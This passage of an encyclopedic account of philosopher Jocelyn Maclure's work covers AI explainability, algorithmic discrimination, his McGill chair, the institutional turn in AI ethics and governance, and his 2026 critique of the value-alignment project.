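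Buijsman, who does not cite Maclure, concludes that accuracy usually isn't enough, even for someone who cares only about results. In most important decisions, a person decides how to use the AI's output, and people use good advice badly. Buijsman describes one experiment in which participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with the help of a system that was 86% accurate, because they mostly stuck with their first answer when the system's answer differed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a highly accurate AI assistant did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

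These results give people who reject public reason a separate motive for wanting explanations. Explanations could help users judge when to trust the system and help others correct its mistakes. In most experiments, standard explanation tools have made little or no difference, but a few explanations designed for a specific task did reduce blind reliance. Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes would no longer apply if an opaque system still produced better results overall. Maclure's argument would still count against such a system, because it concerns what the organization owes the person.

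The recruiters are a problem for Maclure too because, according to Da Silva, he also wanted a human to confirm automated decisions, and a human who has stopped paying attention is a poor safeguard. Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the final decision and to give the AI a role that allows for one. At one insurance company, software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. Every rejected customer therefore gets a decision from someone who can explain it. The same arrangement would work for Anna, and it is the kind of institutional answer that Maclure had in mind.

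In the wider debate, the 34 publications covered by *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) show no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend in opinion over time. Maclure returned to the right to explanation in a 2025 lecture.

### Wrongful discrimination

Maclure's next paper on AI, "AI's Fairness Problem", written with Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, went online in the journal *AI and Ethics* on 16 November 2022, according to McGill University. It begins with some people's hope that automation might reduce discrimination, because an algorithm has no hostility toward anyone and an organization that uses one can define exactly what should count in a decision. The abstract on PhilPeople describes the neutrality of algorithms as only alleged.

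Cossette-Lefebvre and Maclure traced wrongful discrimination to three features of predictive algorithms. The most familiar is that their data and categories can reproduce human prejudice. For example, a model trained on a company's past hiring will learn whom the company used to prefer. They thought writers on the subject too often overlooked the other two. One is that these algorithms assess people by generalizing from others who resemble them, which can wrong an individual even if the generalization is accurate. The other is opacity, which conflicts with the democratic requirement that people be able to learn the grounds of a decision and contest them. They therefore recommended vetting algorithms for undue effects on historically marginalized groups, not letting algorithms systematically replace human judgment, and using them only where the resulting decision can be explained and justified.

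The second feature adds most to the 2021 argument. Auditors can find group disparities without looking inside a model, by comparing its results for different groups, and Da Silva notes that researchers have found serious bias in a medical system that was not explainable. Critics of explainability conclude that nobody needs to look inside a model to find bias, but group comparisons can miss unfair treatment of an individual. A model can approve equal shares of men and women and still refuse one woman because people with her pattern of short-term jobs often default, although she changed jobs to care for a parent and has never missed a payment. She could object only if someone told her that her job history had counted against her.

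It is hard to say when a generalization wrongs someone. Human lenders and doctors generalize too, and nobody could decide anything if they had to treat every case as unique. An explanation doesn't solve this problem, but it lets the applicant and the lender argue about whether a particular generalization was fair to use.

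## The McGill chair and the later work on AI governance (2021 to 2026)

### The Jarislowsky Chair

Stephen Jarislowsky, a Canadian investor and philanthropist, gave McGill C$2 million through his foundation for a chair in the philosophy of technology. McGill matched the gift, bringing the endowment to C$4 million, according to the McGill Reporter's *Tackling the impact of technology on human nature and society*. The university wanted the holder to study the social, ethical and political questions that AI raises, and how technology affects people at every stage of life.

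Ian Gold, a McGill philosopher on the search committee, illustrated the need with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. A self-driving car might someday be in a similar situation, and Gold asked whether the manufacturer, the owner or someone else should decide beforehand what it should do. He thought engineers had not necessarily considered the ethics of such decisions, and that ethicists could not tackle them without understanding the technology.

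McGill advertised the post on PhilJobs in October 2020 under the title *Associate Professor or Professor*. The advertisement listed a broad range of possible research areas, from digital democracy and algorithmic bias to human enhancement. The university wanted someone with a record of institutional leadership who would teach three courses a year, build ties with Montreal's technology industry and organize public events through the Yan P. Lin Centre, a McGill institute for the study of freedom and social orders. The university considered technical training a significant advantage.

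Maclure started in 2021. He had trained as a political philosopher, but he had led the Commission since 2017 and had already written on several of the listed subjects. He had also just edited a book of essays on Charles Taylor with Daniel Weinstock and Jacob Levy, the Lin Centre's director. He continued to lead the Commission until 2024 while holding the chair, and he remains an adjunct professor at Laval.

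In 2023, the University of Bonn gave him a visiting professorship, the Mercator post for "AI in the Human Context", and the Royal Society of Canada elected him a fellow. One of his Bonn talks was titled "AI Ethics: A Deflationary yet Cautionary View", so he was still using the label from his 2019 column after the release of ChatGPT. That year he also published *Civic Freedom in an Age of Diversity*, a volume he edited with Dimitrios Karmis on the public philosophy of his former teacher James Tully (McGill University lists all of these).

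The chair supports a small group of researchers, several of whom write with Maclure. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, his co-author on algorithmic discrimination, became a postdoctoral researcher there and published another paper on the subject with the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Morin-Martel, whose doctorate Maclure supervised with Natalie Stoljar, defended a dissertation on the value of trust in March 2026. In July 2026 McGill University (2026) announced Joshua Skorburg as a visiting fellow. A student with a research fellowship is studying how chatbots with human-like personas affect users' wellbeing.

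In February 2024, Maclure and Morin-Martel discussed a draft on the role of AI ethics with participants who had read it beforehand, according to McGill University's event notice, *AI Ethics’ Institutional Turn* (2024). The published version is Maclure's main statement on AI governance from these years.

### Why codes of ethics changed little

Maclure and Morin-Martel had first made the case in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Await the Law", which they published in Policy Options on 27 September 2023. More than a thousand experts, including Yoshua Bengio, had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Maclure and Morin-Martel found the letter's tone hyperbolic, but agreed that governments had to make regulating AI a priority.

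They began with the spread of ethics codes, writing that major AI companies had adopted nearly 100 non-binding codes in five years, almost all with the same principles, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Other counts include governments and research institutions. According to *Politics by Automatic Means?*, an inventory kept by the NGO AlgorithmWatch had 173 sets of principles, of which only eight were binding agreements. Maclure had served on the scientific committee of the Montreal Declaration, a document of the same kind, so he was partly reassessing an approach he had supported.

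Maclure and Morin-Martel said that studies generally found these codes had only a weak effect on practice. An experiment at North Carolina State University tested for such an effect using the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest computing society, had updated in July 2018. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that called for an ethical decision, and told some of them to consider the code. NC State (2018) reported that the code did not appear to affect their decisions. The experiment measured answers to written scenarios rather than conduct at work, and reading a code is a far weaker influence than years of professional training. The result is good evidence against expecting a published code to change behaviour by itself, but it is little evidence about ethical education in general.

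Maclure and Morin-Martel gave two explanations for the failure in their 2023 article. The first is that abstract principles are too vague to guide anyone without more specific rules. They compared AI with medicine, where doctors internalize the ideal "first, do no harm" but don't have to work out alone what it requires. Respect for a patient's autonomy, for instance, comes with a duty to obtain free, ongoing and informed consent, and a college of physicians can discipline a doctor who ignores its rules. Most AI developers belonged to no such professional order, and no law dealt specifically with their work. They found it unsurprising that people interpreted a word like "transparency" in so many ways.

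Their other explanation was "ethical laundering", now more often called ethics washing, in which a company uses ethics to improve its image and persuade the public that binding law is unnecessary. Maclure and Morin-Martel did not accuse companies of malice, and they praised firms that took ethics seriously voluntarily. But they pointed out that companies exist to make a profit, and thought a democratic state should therefore decide which commercial practices are compatible with the collective interest.

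### The institutional turn

In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) developed this into a proposal about what AI ethics is for. They think it can do useful work if it helps to design organizations and write laws. They reject the view that it should mainly instil principles in the people who work in AI organizations, and also the view that it can only lead to ethics washing. The philosopher Luke Munn comes close to the second view when he calls the flood of AI principles "largely useless". Maclure and Morin-Martel still share much of his assessment of those principles.

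The first part of their proposal concerns how organizations make decisions, and it gives the design of institutions priority over individual practitioners' internalized principles. Suppose an engineer at a recruitment-software company discovers that its model marks down applicants over fifty. If the company relies on her conscience, the outcome depends on whether she is willing to hold up a release and whether her manager listens. If nobody can release a model until a reviewer outside the product team has seen the test results, she only has to report what she found. She still needs enough ethical sense to recognize the problem, and the proposal doesn't dismiss this role for individual ethics.

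Research on AI companies gives this part some support. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) summarizes studies in which practitioners felt that powerful institutions had displaced their responsibility, and in which product plans and release cycles determined the actual decisions. Teaching the engineer better principles would not change her company's release schedule. Maclure had reasoned similarly about judges and courts in 2021.

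*Between bureaucracy and moral truth*, a study of clinical and AI ethics, found, however, that institutional ethics often turns from reasoned judgment into auditing and risk management. The reviewer may then check only whether the engineer filled in the form, and the engineer may stop thinking about fairness because it has become someone else's job. An organization can reduce this risk by making the reviewer discuss difficult cases with the people who built the system, but a company in a hurry will be reluctant to take the time.

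The second part of the proposal is binding law, which Maclure and Morin-Martel consider necessary for two reasons. It gives organizations a motive to change, and it helps establish what high-level principles mean, which they call "semantic determination". A lender might claim to be transparent because it publishes a technical report, because it tells customers that they are dealing with software, or because it gives every rejected applicant a reason. The last of these costs the most, so a lender has little incentive to do it unless the law entitles applicants to a reason.

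The two parts depend on each other. Maclure and Morin-Martel argue that even promising proposals for putting principles into practice need binding legal norms to be effective. In the example of the recruitment company, managers could overrule the reviewer, or abolish the post, the first time a review delayed a profitable release. That would be harder if the law required an independent review.

Thomas Ferretti had already argued before 2025, in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, that government regulation should take priority over self-regulation. He thought principles need democratic approval, stable compliance and efficient implementation, and that governments are in principle best placed to provide all three. Where adequate regulation doesn't exist yet, he thought a company's first ethical duty was to help governments create it. Maclure and Morin-Martel's more distinctive claim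 is that law also supplies part of the meaning of ethical principles, so companies cannot simply settle their ethics first and leave enforcement for later.

But legislators also use general words, which regulators, courts and interpretive projects then have to make specific. In February 2025 the chair publicized one such project, AIOLIA, a European-led effort with partners in Canada and Asia that aims to work out what the EU's AI Act requires in practice. The advantage of a law over a voluntary code is that somebody has the authority to settle disputes over what its words mean.

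### Can the law keep up with AI?

One objection to legislation is that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, and Canada's experience supports it. In 2023 Maclure and Morin-Martel wrote that Canada needed to adopt Bill C-27, a federal bill with rules for "high-impact" AI systems. The bill was already before Parliament in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, but Canada still had no AI legislation in March 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Maclure and Morin-Martel also wanted Quebec to lead the other provinces by passing its own law, but by the spring of 2026 the province had produced administrative measures and consultations.

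Canada's voluntary code for AI developers did no better, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had not signed it by 9 March 2025. The law's slow progress is thus a practical difficulty for Maclure and Morin-Martel, but not a reason to return to the approach they criticized.

Their own answer in 2023 was that ethics can guide the law when social change overwhelms it. Ethicists can work out what a rule should protect before legislators are ready to draft it. This work is useful, but it doesn't protect anyone from a harmful system that a company releases while the bill is in committee.

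A better reply, drawn from the first part of the proposal, is that rules about procedure go out of date more slowly than rules about technology. A duty to test a system before release, keep records and name someone who must answer for the results can apply to both a simple hiring model and an AI agent that works for hours without supervision. A rule that names particular techniques may be obsolete within a year or two. But reviewers of the most capable general models may not know which failures to test for. The institutional approach is therefore most convincing for banks, employers and government agencies that use AI for a defined purpose, and less so for the companies building the most advanced models.

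The speed of technology may not fully explain the delay, either. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that the excess of principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority is as serious a problem as any gap in regulation. If he is right, some of the delay comes from institutions that keep issuing declarations, and faster drafting alone would not eliminate it.

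Maclure and Morin-Martel restated their position in French in "Pour un tournant institutionnel en éthique de l'IA", a chapter published in February 2026 in a volume honouring Luc Bégin, Maclure's successor at the Commission.

### Other writings and lectures since 2024

Maclure has continued to speak about public reason and what organizations owe to people they judge by algorithm. He lectured on "AI Within the Limits of Public Reason" in May 2024 at Southampton, where he earned his doctorate, and gave a seminar on "AI, Public Reason and the Right to Explanation" in Barcelona in November 2025. In a talk at Aarhus University, he asked when and why algorithmic generalizations are morally wrong, a question his paper with Cossette-Lefebvre had left partly open. The talk's title mentions negligence and disrespect for individual moral agency.

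He also wrote about echo chambers, the online settings in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold, in "Que sont les chambres d'écho?", published in *La Presse* in November 2024. A piece on the chair's website the following January argues that politics has always made it hard to accept facts and opinions that challenge one's beliefs, and that AI algorithms make this worse. According to its headline, overcoming echo chambers takes both institutional and individual commitment. This is compatible with the institutional turn, which never treated individual effort as worthless, but readers have more choice in what they read and whom they believe than employees have under a company's procedures.

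Maclure connects AI with his older interests in two publications. In September 2025 the chair announced an article on digital avatars of the dead and their place in mourning, which he wrote with Cossette-Lefebvre, Karina Vold, Christophe Facal and Isabelle Dumont, his earlier co-author on conscientious objection in medicine. His chapter with Flavie Chevalier on semantic understanding, or whether an AI system grasps what words mean, came out in November 2025 in *Vocabulaire critique de l'intelligence artificielle*, edited by Thierry Ménissier.

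In March 2025 Maclure joined Jonathan Simon and Heather Alexander for a public roundtable at McGill, "Should We Worry About the Welfare of AI?", which McGill University (2025) listed among the chair's events. AI welfare is a moral concern only if AI systems can have interests of their own, for example because they can suffer. Most of Maclure's work on AI is about harm to people, which is a separate question.

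### The 2026 keynote on value alignment

McGill announced that Maclure would give a keynote lecture, "AI Ethics and Governance: Why the Value-Alignment Project is Misguided", at a Montreal workshop on 18 August 2026. The workshop was on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that specifies what a system must do. Its organizers were concerned that developers often build and deploy AI without clearly specifying what would make it responsible and trustworthy (RETRAI, 2026).

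In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that aligning AI with human preferences is urgent because people are handing consequential tasks to AI agents whose pace, scale and opacity make them very hard to supervise. They add that the social norms and institutional structures that apply to people do not constrain these agents. A defender of alignment can accept much of what Maclure says about institutions and still want the systems themselves to behave well, because no supervisor can check every action of such a fast agent.

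Stuart Russell, who wrote a chapter with Maclure in 2021, thinks critics misunderstand AI alignment when they make the common objection that humanity has no single set of values to align a machine with. In a reply that Nathan Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said that nobody he knew in the field believed in putting one universal set of values into machines. He speaks instead of preferences, meaning how much a person wants one outcome rather than another, from a pizza to the survival of the human race. He thinks a machine should learn to predict each person's preferences, using a separate model for each person if necessary, and should treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

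People's preferences conflict, so a machine that affects many people also needs a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell suggested that a simple utilitarian system, which adds up everyone's satisfaction, would reflect the plurality of human values. But this is itself a contested moral principle, because enough small benefits to a majority can outweigh a serious loss to a few. Russell acknowledged that any decision-maker, human or machine, would face such trade-offs, and said that the right to life should override a religious belief that requires killing. People who reason sincerely and well will still disagree about where else to set limits, so somebody has to decide, and others will ask what gives them the right to decide.

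Other critics have raised similar objections. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so developers can't fully align it. This objection is strong against promises of complete alignment but weaker against Russell, who expects a machine's knowledge of human preferences to remain incomplete and wants it to act accordingly.

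McGill's announcement gives the title of Maclure's keynote without a summary. "Misguided" could apply to the goal of alignment, to the idea that there are human values to align with, or to giving the project priority over law and institutions. Only the first reading would put him in direct conflict with Russell.

In September 2026 the École de technologie supérieure, an engineering school in Montreal, named Maclure the 2026 fellow of its program in leadership and collective responsibility. The fellowship's program consisted of an inaugural lecture on 21 September and three panels, with Maclure as host, on how AI is transforming society.
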